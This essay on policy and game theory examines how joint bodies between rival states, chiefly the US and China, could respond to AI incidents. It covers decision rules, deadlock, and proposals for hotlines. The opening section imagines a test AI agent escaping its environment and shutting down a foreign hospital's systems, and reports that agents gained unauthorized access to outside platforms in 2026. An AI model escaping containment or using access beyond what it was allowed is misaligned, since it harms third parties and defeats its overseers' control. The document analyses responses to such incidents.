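# Joint bodies for responding to AI incidents between rival states or developers: decision rules and deadlock

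## What a joint incident body does, and what exists so far

A joint body for AI incidents is a standing commission, council or working group through which rivals respond together when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm that crosses from one rival to another. The rivals may be states or developers, meaning the companies and laboratories that train advanced AI models. As of 4 December 2026, no such body with decision-making power appears to exist. The closest equivalent is a September 2026 agreement between the United States and China to hold a dialogue on AI and open a communication line for incidents. Most knowledge of how joint bodies work or deadlock therefore comes from other fields.

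A joint incident body would handle cases like this invented one. A company in one country is testing an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out long tasks on its own. The agent gets out of its test environment and into the network of a hospital group in another country, and the admissions system goes down. Technicians at the hospital trace the traffic to a foreign data centre. Their government cannot tell whether the agent got there without anyone directing it, whether a criminal paid to use it, or whether the other country's intelligence service sent it. The company's own government may know even less, since the company may not have noticed the escape or may have kept quiet about it.

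The case is plausible. In 2026 agents from the American developer OpenAI got into the AI platform Hugging Face and into an Australian government health data portal. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to internet resources in either country would be a likely reason for one government to alert the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, and his example was also a hospital shut down by an accidental AI-driven cyberattack. His colleague Melanie Sisson separated accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks. That distinction is sensible, but in the hospital case nobody can tell on the first day which kind of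 incident it is.

It helps to define an AI incident without reference to intent, as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or nearly causes serious harm. This definition covers a hospital outage even before anyone knows the cause.

### Four tasks, and which of them need a joint decision

A joint body could do up to four things about the hospital: warn, establish the facts, judge how serious the matter is, and act.

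Warning, or notification, requires the least from members because one side only has to tell the other that an incident has happened. The two governments have to set up the communication line beforehand, and if they want warning to be a duty, they also have to agree on a trigger, the condition that starts the process. When an incident happens, one official calls another without needing a joint decision.

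Establishing the facts is harder because the evidence lies on both sides of the border. The developer has the agent's logs and the hospital has the damaged servers. Each government can investigate its own half and share what it finds. A joint inquiry also requires whoever holds the logs to let others examine them, so it depends on the holder's consent even if the members never vote. The hospital's government will also want a way to verify the other government's account without relying on trust. If the two accounts still conflict, the body can publish both. It needs a decision rule only if it must settle on a single finding.

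Two governments can disagree about how severe an incident is as long as no joint consequence depends on the answer. Sisson, for example, thought the leaders of both countries should quickly be told of an incident involving nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. Either side could make that judgement alone and place the call. But once the members agree that a "serious" incident triggers a joint consequence, such as suspending a model, classifying the incident also decides whether the model is suspended. A member who opposes the suspension then has a reason to dispute the classification.

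The remaining task is action, and a government can take much of it alone. The hospital's government can cut the connection, and the developer's government can order the company to stop the test. A joint response is action that the members take together or on a common decision, such as suspending a model, isolating systems or opening an inquiry. It matters most when one side's effort is useless without the other's, as when copies of the agent are running on servers in both countries. Here the body needs a decision rule, which specifies whose agreement it must have before it can act.

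A body with a decision rule can deadlock. Suppose that suspending the model for a week would do 2 units of harm to the developer's country and spare the hospital's country 10. Both countries must agree, and the developer's country refuses, so the model keeps running and the two countries together are 8 units worse off than if they had suspended it. A body is deadlocked when it cannot decide, so the default outcome (what happens if nobody decides anything) stands, and another outcome would have left its members better off overall. A body that holds back because the suspension would do more harm than good is not deadlocked, though the two may look the same to an outsider. A line that only carries warnings cannot deadlock because it has nothing to decide, but it fails if nobody calls.

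### The United States and China, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, and the foreign ministry led China's. The two sides discussed the technology's risks but issued no joint statement and set up no standing body.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to set up a joint body for trade, the Board of Trade, which is a useful comparison for the AI arrangement. The board began operating in late September, and its working group on agriculture first met on 23 and 24 November, as reported in News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). That first meeting came six months after the leaders' agreement, even though both governments knew what they wanted to bargain over.

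On 20 September, at talks in Manhattan with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he presented this as a communication channel, not as anything like a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen, were not up for discussion. The Chinese side confirmed that AI had come up but did not at first say whether it accepted the proposal.

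Four days later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry described the Manhattan meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. They had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, but diplomats and security officials ran those talks, whereas tariff negotiators now handle the subject. That may help, because these negotiators meet often and their leaders listen to them. It also brings incident warnings closer to the dispute over chips, and a government that is angry about chips can be slow to cooperate on warnings.

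The agreement came out of Xi's visit to Washington. The White House announced it late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own version on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both include a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", a date for the next exchange, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but the wording differs. The dialogue is the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American version and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. The American version puts the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese version "in November 2026". The channel is for "SI incidents" in the American version and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one.

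Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use the phrase. If Trump's term is just a new name for AI, the difference is only in wording. But in the technical literature, superintelligence means a system well beyond human ability, and an official who used that definition could argue that a fairly ordinary agent loose in a hospital network is not an "SI incident". Nobody has publicly made that argument. A shared definition would resolve the ambiguity, but neither government has published one.

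The two governments also disagree about how AI should be governed globally. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would suffice as a framework for governing AI worldwide, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel and is willing to keep talking with the United States as well, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. For now, a two-member body is therefore the only kind both governments have shown any readiness to build.

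In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that besides the alert line, he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list those topics. Bessent also described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving *its* models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Taken literally, this means the warning comes from the country that made the agent. In the hospital case the other country notices first, and Bessent's description leaves open whether that country may use the same line to ask a question and whether anyone would have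 to answer.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the APEC summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so Bessent's department had a hand in both the dialogue and the restriction. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control; the Chinese account in Global Times (2026) does not mention the incident channel. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said on his return that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks contains that understanding,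 VOA noted, so for now it rests on his word. On the same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) gives no details of what these would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

There is no known report that the promised November exchange took place. A caption in Caixin's opinion piece of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still listed it as due that month. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as the 27th and said that preparations were going ahead under the trade mechanism, with the agenda and participants under discussion. Those details come from a single source. The next occasion for the two sides to meet is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi plans to attend, according to the Russian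 weekly Argumenty i Fakty, in *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Reporters expect the unfinished business there to be tariffs.

### What the two governments have not published

Berkowitz noted the day after the agreement that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what sort of notice each side would give. About seven weeks later, EconoTimes still found no public information on the threshold, who would staff the line, or what either government should do after receiving an alert. Nothing reported from Shenzhen settled these points. The governments have named the politicians who lead the talks, Bessent and He, but no duty officer or office that would answer a call at night. There is also no decision rule, as one would expect of a forum whose stated purpose is to exchange views.

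Some of this may exist in documents that neither side has released, since governments do not usually publish their hotline numbers. Two months is also a short time by the standard of the Board of Trade. But unlike a hotline number, a threshold would have to be known by many people outside government. Triolo observed that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents. Those companies would need to be told what to look for. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that the relationship will allow.

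If the two governments, or any other rivals, want to go further, they have to choose who decides, and there are five views on that. The most modest is that rivals should warn each other and decide nothing jointly, which leaves no decision for anyone to block. The second is that they should act together only when every member consents, because a state or company will not carry out a measure that others have forced on it. The third is that one member should not be able to stop a response the rest need, so a majority should decide, or an independent authority where there are only two members. The fourth is that members could agree on the response in advance and let it take effect when the trigger occurs, unless they stop it. The fifth is that each member should keep the right to act alone, since the hospital's government cannot be expected to wait for a committee while the agent is still in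 the network.

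## How decision rules lead to action or deadlock

In a body with two members, simple majority, supermajority (a required share of votes above one half, such as two thirds) and unanimity all require both members to vote in favour. Each member therefore has a veto, the power to block a decision that the other wants, and choosing a different one of these rules does not change that. The members can still choose the default outcome, name a tie-breaker, delegate some decisions to an office that does not need their votes, and settle what each of them may do alone.

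### Vetoes and the default outcome

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement a change requires. A body's possible decisions are therefore the outcomes that every veto player prefers to the default. Suppose a faulty model run by a company in country A harms country B. A would rather suspend the model for up to 3 days than do nothing, and B wants 7 days but prefers any suspension to none. Any suspension of up to 3 days can then pass. If a third member with a veto will accept at most 1 day, the limit falls to 1 day. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of possible decisions or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it.

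It also matters who makes the proposal. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed a model in which one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal and the default stands if the other refuses. Suppose B is the proposer and wants a 7-day suspension. If the default is no suspension, B proposes 3 days, the most A will accept. If the default is instead a 14-day suspension, A will accept anything shorter, so B proposes 7 days and A agrees, though B has gained no votes.

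Sometimes no length of suspension suits both sides, and the body deadlocks. Suppose suspending the model costs A 10 in lost business and B 2, because some of B's firms use the model too. The suspension prevents damage of 8 to A and 30 to B, so A loses 2 overall and B gains 28. A vetoes the suspension, and the two countries forgo a joint gain of 26.

A payment from B to A would break the deadlock. Anything above 2 leaves A better off than under the default, and anything below 28 leaves B better off. B might offer a tariff cut instead of money. Such a deal is harder between rivals than the arithmetic suggests, because B would be rewarding the country whose company caused the trouble, and a country that expects compensation has less reason to prevent the next incident. The price also depends on what B can do alone. If B could cut itself off from A's networks at a cost of 12 and so avoid 20 of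 the damage, it would be 8 better off. It would then pay at most 20 for the suspension, so A would keep its veto but could charge less for lifting it.

The agreement could instead reverse the default, so that an alert suspends the model until both countries agree to resume. This is a form of reverse consensus, in which a measure takes effect unless every member agrees to stop it. Some treaties already use such a rule. In the incident above, the model is suspended and the countries jointly gain 26 without either paying the other. If the alert is false, however, the suspension averts no damage. A still loses 10 and B still loses 2, but B's AI companies gain 5 by picking up A's customers, so B nets 3 by refusing to let A resume. Together the two countries are 7 worse off, and A would have to pay B between 3 and 10 to get its model back.

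If both sides knew all these numbers and could pay each other freely, they would reach the better outcome under either default, and the default would affect only who pays whom. Without payments, each default produces the worse outcome in one of the two cases, so which default is better depends on how often alerts are real. If a share *q* of alerts are real, starting from suspension gains 26*q* and loses 7(1 − *q*) on average compared with letting the model run, so suspension is the better default when *q* exceeds 7/33, or about 21%.

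However, changing the default will reduce the share of alerts that are real if B can raise them freely, because B gains from every false alert that halts A's model. A time limit on the suspension would cap what B can gain this way. Under the ordinary default, A has an incentive to play down a real incident.

### Votes on uncertain evidence

In these examples both countries know whether the incident is real, but in practice they have to judge from incomplete evidence in the first hours. Suppose each member reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, and votes accordingly. If a two-member body acts only when both vote to suspend, it catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of real incidents and acts on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of false alarms. If either member can trigger the suspension, the body misses a real incident only when both misread it. It then catches 96% of real incidents but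 also acts on 36% of false alarms. The same arithmetic applies to larger bodies.

| Body and rule | Real incidents acted on | False alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Two members, both must agree | 64% | 4% |
| Two members, either can trigger | 96% | 36% |
| Two members and a neutral tie-breaker | 90% | 10% |
| Five members, all must agree | 33% | 0.03% |
| Five members, four must agree | 74% | 0.7% |
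| Five members, three must agree | 94% | 6% |

A five-member body that requires unanimity fails to act on two out of three real incidents, even though every member is a fairly good judge and wants to act on real incidents. This happens without anyone obstructing a decision, because at least one of the five members usually misreads the evidence.

In the two-member body, moving from "both must agree" to "either can trigger" raises the share of real incidents caught and the share of false alarms acted on by 32 percentage points each. The increases are equal because, when two equally reliable members disagree, their readings cancel out, and the chance that the incident is real stays the same as before anyone looked. Deciding what to do about a split vote is therefore the same as choosing a default. With the losses given above, the better choice in both cases is to act if more than about 21% of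 alerts are real.

A tie-breaker does better than either rule for split votes because it adds a third reading of the evidence. But it must read that evidence as well as the members can, so somebody has to show it the logs. Deciding split votes by coin toss would give 80% and 20%, the same as letting one member decide alone.

All these figures depend heavily on members making their mistakes independently. If both governments rely on the same logs, and A's company supplied them, B's reading adds little to A's. In the extreme case, where all members make the same mistakes, every rule gives 80% and 20%, the same as one member deciding alone.

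### Members who think about how the others will vote

The table also assumes that each member votes according to its own reading of the evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer dropped that assumption for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), and an incident body that must be unanimous to suspend has the same structure as a jury that must be unanimous to convict. A strategic member considers when its vote will change the outcome, which under unanimity happens only if every other member has voted to suspend.

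Suppose real incidents and false alarms are equally common, and mistakes in either direction are equally bad. One member of the five-member body reads the evidence as a false alarm, but the other four have all voted to suspend, each following its own reading. Four readings then point to a real incident and one to a false alarm. Each reading shifts the odds by a factor of four, so the odds are 64 to 1 that the incident is real, and the doubtful member should vote to suspend. But if every doubtful member reasons this way, the votes no longer contain any information, and a doubtful member would do better to trust its own reading.

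The model settles between the two. Let *s* be the share of the time that a member who reads "false alarm" votes to suspend anyway. Each member then votes to suspend with probability 0.8 + 0.2*s* in a real incident and 0.2 + 0.8*s* in a false alarm. A doubtful member's own reading makes a false alarm four times as likely as a real incident. It is indifferent between its two votes when four other votes to suspend exactly offset that:

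((0.8 + 0.2*s*) / (0.2 + 0.8*s*))⁴ = 4

This gives *s* ≈ 0.56. Under unanimity, the body now acts on 63% of real incidents, up from 33% under honest voting, but it also acts on 11% of false alarms, up from almost none. Simple majority does better on both counts, acting on 94% of real incidents and 6% of false alarms. Unanimity therefore leads to more mistaken action here than simple majority does, although it is meant to prevent it.

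Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that the probability of convicting an innocent defendant can even rise as the jury grows. Likewise, the body in this example acts on 4% of false alarms with two members, 8% with three and 11% with five. For two members, the equation puts *s* at zero, so honest voting only just survives. But if both governments initially think an alert is more likely real than not, a government that doubts it will go along with the other. A council of a dozen AI companies would face the full problem. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports that people in laboratory experiments do vote against their own evidence under unanimity.

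Jurors talk before they vote, however, and governments would too. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) adds two features of real trials to the model: a non-binding straw poll before the vote and the possibility of a mistrial. It identifies conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity performs better than other rules. The straw poll works when members want the same thing. Each member reports its reading of the evidence, everyone sees the total, and they all vote the same way under any rule. A mistrial allows another try, which is less attractive to an incident body because the faulty model may keep running in the meantime.

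The straw poll becomes unreliable if members differ in how much evidence they want before acting and know this about each other. A member that is quick to act will slant its report to persuade the cautious ones, who will discount it. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, found that the effect of members being unsure of each other's caution depends on the voting rule.

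In one example, a body has three members, and each has seen either a warning sign or a reassuring one. Quick members would support a suspension if any of the three had seen a warning, while cautious members would support one only if all three had. Under unanimity, a quick member that has seen a reassuring sign loses nothing by claiming to have seen a warning. The claim changes the outcome only if it persuades a cautious member, which requires that the other two members have both seen warnings, and in that case the quick member wants the suspension anyway. If it learns that nobody has seen a warning, it can still vote no.

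Under majority rule the same lie is risky because it may convince two other quick members to suspend when none of the three has seen any warning, and the liar's own no vote cannot stop them. If signs are right 80% of the time, the condition for honesty implies that both kinds of member report truthfully when each of the other members has between about a 36% and 64% chance of being cautious.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen then prove a more general theorem for bodies of two or more members. Under unanimity, members disclose everything they know only if all of them know that, given the full evidence, they would always agree on what to do. Doraszelski, Gerardi and Squintani (2003), in *Communication and Voting With Double-Sided Information*, had already studied a case in which two players vote on whether to form a partnership of uncertain value, and full disclosure fails there too. Two rival states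 are therefore unlikely to disclose everything, since they cannot escape unanimity by choosing another voting rule and can hardly be certain that they want the same thing. They may still tell each other a good deal, because the theorem does not rule out partial disclosure.

It also assumes that members can claim anything and nobody can check. That assumption fails when members can produce evidence that the other side can authenticate, such as a server log. Unanimity may then even encourage disclosure, because whoever wants action has to satisfy the most sceptical member, who can treat a missing log as a bad sign.

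### Separating the "no" from the veto

One problem with unanimity is that a no vote can mean either that a member's evidence points against the measure or that the measure would damage the member's interests whatever the evidence shows. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, study a rule that separates these meanings by letting members vote yes, no or veto. The measure passes if it gets the required number of yes votes and no member vetoes it.

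If the five-member body requires three yes votes, a member that reads the incident as a false alarm can now vote no without deciding the outcome alone. It also has no reason to veto, because a veto would change the outcome only if at least three other members had read the incident as real. If no member has an overriding interest against suspension, the body gets the same results as under simple majority, 94% and 6%. A member that does have such an interest can still block suspension.

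Bouton and colleagues prove that when members are equally cautious, none is worse off under this rule than under unanimity, even after seeing their own evidence, so in principle none should object to the change. Consensus, under which a decision passes if no member formally objects, is no better than unanimity in their model, because silence counts as a yes and a member still has only two choices.

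The United Nations Security Council arrived at a rule like this through practice. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and the UN Charter also requires the concurring votes of the five permanent members. On a plain reading, that makes a permanent member's abstention a veto, but the Council soon stopped treating abstentions that way. Bouton and colleagues cite a count in which 300 of the 1,068 resolutions adopted between 1946 and 1997 passed without the explicit support of all five. In December 1973 one passed with all five abstaining. Contemporary observers thought that the Council would otherwise have adopted very few substantive decisions in its early years. That is plausible, although some of the states that abstained might have voted yes if abstaining had blocked the resolution.

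Members could also use the separate veto in a way that weakens this result. If they habitually veto whenever they have doubts, the new option goes unused and the body behaves exactly as it would under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues think this less likely than the good outcome, but rival governments might well behave this way.

A more serious limitation is that the rule helps only with disagreement over evidence. In the example of the suspended model, country A lost 2 on balance even though the incident was real and both sides knew it, so A would still veto under this rule. When the developer's country also bears the burden of the response, a better voting rule cannot replace the payment from B or a different default.

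The model also assumes at least three members. A two-member version would suspend the AI system if one country voted for suspension and the other voted no without vetoing. Every split vote without a veto would then lead to action, which, by the earlier calculation, is worthwhile only if enough alerts are real. The attraction of this version is that a government could let the response go ahead without endorsing its rival's account of the incident.

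### Why agreement takes time

Members may also be slow to reach a decision they both want because each is unsure how little the other would accept. In the first example, B knew that the suspension would leave A worse off by 2. Suppose instead that B thinks A's net loss is 2 with probability two-thirds and 20 with probability one-third. A will claim 20 in either case. If B can make only one offer, offering 20 secures the suspension for certain and leaves B a gain of 8. Offering just over 2 leaves B a gain of nearly 26 if A accepts, but A accepts only two times in three, so B's average gain is about 17. B therefore makes the low offer. One time in three, A's loss really is 20, so A refuses and the model keeps running, even though a deal would have left the two countries 8 better off together.

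B could raise its offer the next day. But if A expects this, it has a reason to refuse the first offer even when its loss is only 2, and each side then waits for the other to yield.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models such waiting as a war of attrition. Two states can choose between two agreements. Both prefer either one to none, but each has its own favourite, and neither gets any benefit until one of them gives in. In his model the agreement is worth 1 a year to the two states together. State 1 receives *x* of this under its favourite and *y* under the other, and the rest goes to state 2. While they hold out, the states suffer yearly costs of *c*₁ and *c*₂ from not cooperating, and both discount the future at a rate *r*. If neither yields at once, the expected time until they agree is

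*T* = (*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

Suppose each state gets 0.7 a year from the agreement it prefers and 0.3 from the other, and loses 0.2 a year during the stand-off. They take four years on average to agree at a discount rate of 10%, and eight at 5%. States that care more about the future hold out for longer, because better terms will benefit them for many years and because conceding tomorrow is hardly worse for them than conceding today. This goes against a common view in the study of international cooperation that a long future together makes rivals more cooperative. Fearon accepts that a long future helps them keep an agreement, but it also gives them more to fight over before they reach one.

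An incident threshold for the United States and China is a bargain of this type, since whatever threshold they accept now could bind both for years. They could put off settling the terms until an incident forces them to, and the formula does predict a shorter delay when a stand-off causes greater losses. If each state loses 50 a year instead of 0.2, the expected delay at a 10% discount rate falls from four years to about two weeks, which is still far too long for a hospital without an admissions system.

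These numbers illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. Fearon allows only two possible agreements, whereas diplomats can usually find something in between. He defends this simplification partly by arguing that a government may have to rebuild agreement among its own ministries and interest groups before it can make a new offer, so in practice the sides often do wait. In some of the model's outcomes, one state gives in immediately.

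A quick agreement can also be a bad sign. If both states expect neither version of the deal to hold, they have nothing to gain from haggling, and either may accept the other's terms at once without intending to keep them.

In the model, whether a deal will hold depends on how patient the states are and how long a violation goes unnoticed or unanswered. The model multiplies the discount rate, which is lower for more patient states, by this detection lag, so halving the lag helps enforcement exactly as much as halving the discount rate. But a lower discount rate also prolongs bargaining, while the detection lag does not appear in the formula for delay. Rivals that learn to detect violations sooner can therefore make their agreement more secure without giving themselves a further reason to hold out over its terms.

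## Warn each other and decide nothing jointly

Vetoes, slanted reports and long stand-offs arise because members have to decide something together. If rivals only warn each other, there is no vote to block, and the body cannot deadlock. In the hospital case, the developer's government would call as soon as it learned of the escape. It would say that a company's test agent was loose, which addresses the agent was using and what the company was doing to stop it. The hospital's government could then block the traffic without waiting for agreement, and it would have less reason to mistake the outage for an attack.

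Joining also restricts a government very little. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the September arrangement between the United States and China as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and may lower the risk of accidental escalation. She notes that it has no enforcement or verification and leaves the balance of AI power unchanged. These limits make joining easier, though they will disappoint anyone hoping for arms control. In a November interview reported by AsiaOne, for example, Bessent could say both that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and that competition would not affect the understanding on human control of military AI.

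A warning line can also start soon. In Fearon's bargaining model, states hold out for better terms because the terms will bind them for years. A voluntary warning line doesn't bind anyone, so a government that dislikes the first version can accept it and ask for changes later.

The earlier example of a faulty model shows roughly what a warning is worth. If country B learned of the fault in time, it would gain 8 by cutting itself off from A's networks, whereas suspending the model would gain the two countries a combined 26. A body that only warns can secure the 8 but forgoes the other 18. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the rivals would ever have agreed to suspend the model.

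### What the proposals would set up

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), published in June 2024 soon after the Geneva talks, proposes either a dedicated line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines. In one of its scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China that whatever the drone is doing is unintended, which a phone call can do. In another, China learns that a model trained in a third country is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two powers have minutes to avert a catastrophe. In that case, somebody still has to decide what to do about the model after the call.

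Ruhl also suggests copying the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents and some planned missile launches. An AI version could cover large training runs and the deployment of new military systems, so some notices would go out before anything had gone wrong.

The most detailed design is in Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The paper proposes a bilateral channel because the two countries lead in advanced AI and more members would bring competing agendas. The channel would be voluntary and carry only technical facts about dangers that both sides share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by criminals or terrorists. It would cover only sudden events that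 endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response, which excludes a model whose performance slowly deteriorates.

Attacks that clearly come from a state would go through other channels, but doubtful cases such as the hospital's would stay within this channel's scope. Elmgren and Koh also rule out using the channel to argue about attribution. That is awkward, because the hospital's government most wants to know who sent the agent. But a notice giving the company's name, the time of the escape and the addresses involved would make an accident easier to believe, even if it did not address blame.

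Three tiers would determine when the two sides use the channel and how it works in each case. Elmgren and Koh base them on the distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, draws between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards institute, describes information sharing as a continuous exchange for learning and prevention, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. Elmgren and Koh prefer the word "notification" because "reporting" suggests a regulatory duty. Between emergencies, staff would keep exchanging routine information so that the people who received the first serious alert would have used the line before.

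They suggest civilian agencies as hosts, arguing that political shocks disrupt military contacts more easily. In the United States, the State Department could lead, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests advanced models. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator, or the regulator could lead. The Treasury and Vice Premier He, who conduct the talks, have no operating role in this scheme.

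Elmgren also co-wrote, with Sarah Godek, an IAPS proposal that would surround the alert line with regular meetings. The AI Risk and Incident Dialogue in Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would have four functions:

1. developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
2. exchanging information routinely on risks, incidents and domestic rules;
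3. establishing procedures for notification;
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. The governments would introduce this structure in phases. Unlike the civilian alert line, the dialogue would include military subgroups, and Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world. The review function is valuable because a government that keeps sending late or misleading notices would at least face questions about them.

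In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) go further in keeping bargaining out. They propose regular meetings of technical experts on a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with building biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The experts would compare ways of testing models before release and keeping them inside safe environments, and might commit to contacting each other between meetings if something urgent happened. The agenda would exclude chip controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models.

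MacCarthy and Schonander call this kind of cooperation "parallel", a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government adopts a safeguard because it thinks the safeguard is wise, whether or not the other does the same. Their example is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but each would have kept to it anyway. Parallel action is limited to measures that each side would take for its own sake. This rules out the suspension in the earlier example, which left country A worse off by 2. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines and limits on releasing models until the two governments trust each other more.

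Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, presents a Chinese version of this view in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao warns that a distrustful government may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from an attack. Xiao would first designate emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. Both countries still have to build official capacity, because companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments hold the authority, but they could draw up a list of contacts now.

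People who have negotiated with China have reason to favour modest aims. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former officials and six participants in unofficial AI safety talks to rate twelve possible topics for dialogue. The officials gave only two a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The two groups disagreed about feasibility, but both broadly thought the cooperation valuable. The sample was small, and its thirteen members were drawn largely from Kimmel's contacts.

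### The record of earlier channels

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly diplomatic messages travelled. The Soviet embassy in Washington had been sending its cables by telegraph messenger, and the ambassador later recalled hoping that the man would not stop on the way. Ruhl notes that leaders later used the line during the Six-Day War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

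The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a problem closer to that of stray AI agents. American and Soviet warships were shadowing each other at close range, and an accident could look like an attack. The two navies agreed on signals for announcing manoeuvres and on rules of conduct, such as not aiming weapons at each other's ships in mock attacks. Naval attachés passed on information about collisions, and delegations met each year to review incidents. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and dangerous encounters became less common. But the navies had also accepted rules of conduct, so the decline cannot be credited to talking alone. Ruhl reports that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has cited the agreement as a model for managing the rivalry with the United States.

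The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, are the best precedent for a warning channel in routine use. Staff in Washington and Moscow sent each other written notices of missile launches and, later, the data that arms control treaties required. Under the New START treaty alone, they exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023. Russia then suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would keep giving notice of launches under a separate 1988 agreement, so the commitment to warn outlasted the more ambitious ones, at least on paper. Elmgren and Koh would staff an AI version like the American centre, which has a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy, but with someone from CAISI as deputy.

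The United States and China have a thinner record. In 1998 they set up a hotline between their capitals and signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren take this agreement as their model and conclude that the two countries can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see a benefit. Their conclusion is broadly right, but China cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the officers did not meet again until April 2024.

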